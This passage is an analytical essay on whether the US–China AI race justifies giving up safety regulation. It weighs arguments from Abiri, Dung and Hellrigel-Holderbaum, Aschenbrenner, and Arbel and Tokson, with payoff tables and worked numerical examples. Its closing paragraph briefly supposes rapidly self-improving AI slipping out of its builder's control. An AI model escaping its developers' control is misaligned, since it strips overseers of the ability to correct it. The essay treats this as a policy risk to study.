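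Extra teams usually raise the risk too, so a domestic law can help. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, the Chinese team still has 0.5, and enmity is 1. Without a law, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.02 without falling behind its American competitor. A law that bound both American developers could raise this to almost 0.3 without letting the Chinese team win. If the law required 0.5, however, the Chinese team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. In this model, the race argument has force only against rules that slow the leader by more than its lead over China.

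The model is based on the assumptions that there is a single race with one winner and that every precaution slows whoever takes it. Abiri disputes that precautions always slow development, and Arbel and Tokson dispute that there will be only one winner.

### Whether giving up rules makes a country safer

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to gain speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first helps national security more than haste harms it.

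He doubts a lead would last, because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Computation became cheaper, developers published much of their work, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

That evidence also supports the case against such rules, because a country could lose a lead of only months under a burdensome rule. Abiri accepts that the trade might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, so someone who believes in the dominance doctrine can accept his measurements and still reject his conclusion.

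Abiri argues that good regulation can even speed up innovation. British financial companies that completed tests in a regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial of new products, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the companies that were admitted and finished may have been more promising from the start. Abiri's claim that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one is more persuasive.

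Abiri's case is strongest on security. If Americans rush out a model that can help design a bioweapon, rivals and criminals may have the same ability within months. Whether a safety rule is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the risk of an accident and the risk of China taking the lead. Suppose someone thinks China taking the lead would be ten times as bad as the accident a rule is meant to prevent. If the rule makes a Chinese lead 0.1 percentage points more likely, it must cut the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile.

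### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a country's own interests. By racing they mean letting the goal of getting there first drive AI policy. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise two of them. These are the payoffs for the United States:

| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States does not race | 3 | 0 |
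| United States races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original payoffs, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race because haste makes several catastrophes more likely. Making AI do what its developers intend would prevent some of these, but it would not, for example, stop a country from starting a war to keep its rival from winning.

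Racing alone has less benefit because the winner might not be able to dominate its rivals. It might need to be many generations ahead rather than one, and rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centers.

Even with the revised numbers, the United States never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that American restraint makes China less likely to race. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance of China racing by more than a third. If restraint lowered that chance from 90% to 50%, for instance, the expected American payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

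The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a war first, and that Washington would actually use the time for safety. Aschenbrenner's reasoning also supports binding rules, since a law could make every American developer use some of the lead for safety.

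### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson say in Lawfare that the AI race has no finish line like the Moon landing. Military technology spreads, they argue, so a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it. They also think the leader's progress helps its followers advance. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train on the answers.

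Arbel and Tokson still think a lead in AI is worth having, but no more than a lead in other competitive industries, where governments weigh a rule's benefits against its costs.

A country can lead even in a competition with no end, and small delays could erode its lead, though very slowly. If a rule made American developers permanently 1% slower than Chinese ones, a nine-month lead would last 75 years. If it made them 10% slower, the lead would last seven and a half years.

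Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. The American advantage in compute relies on chips made with those machines, so it may last longer than an advantage in algorithms.

AI that improves itself is the hardest case for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement and let rivals catch up. METR later found no obvious barrier to further acceleration, which counts against this expectation, at least for the next year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better answer is that a country has won only if it still controls the AI it has built. Very rapid self-improvement makes keeping control less likely.
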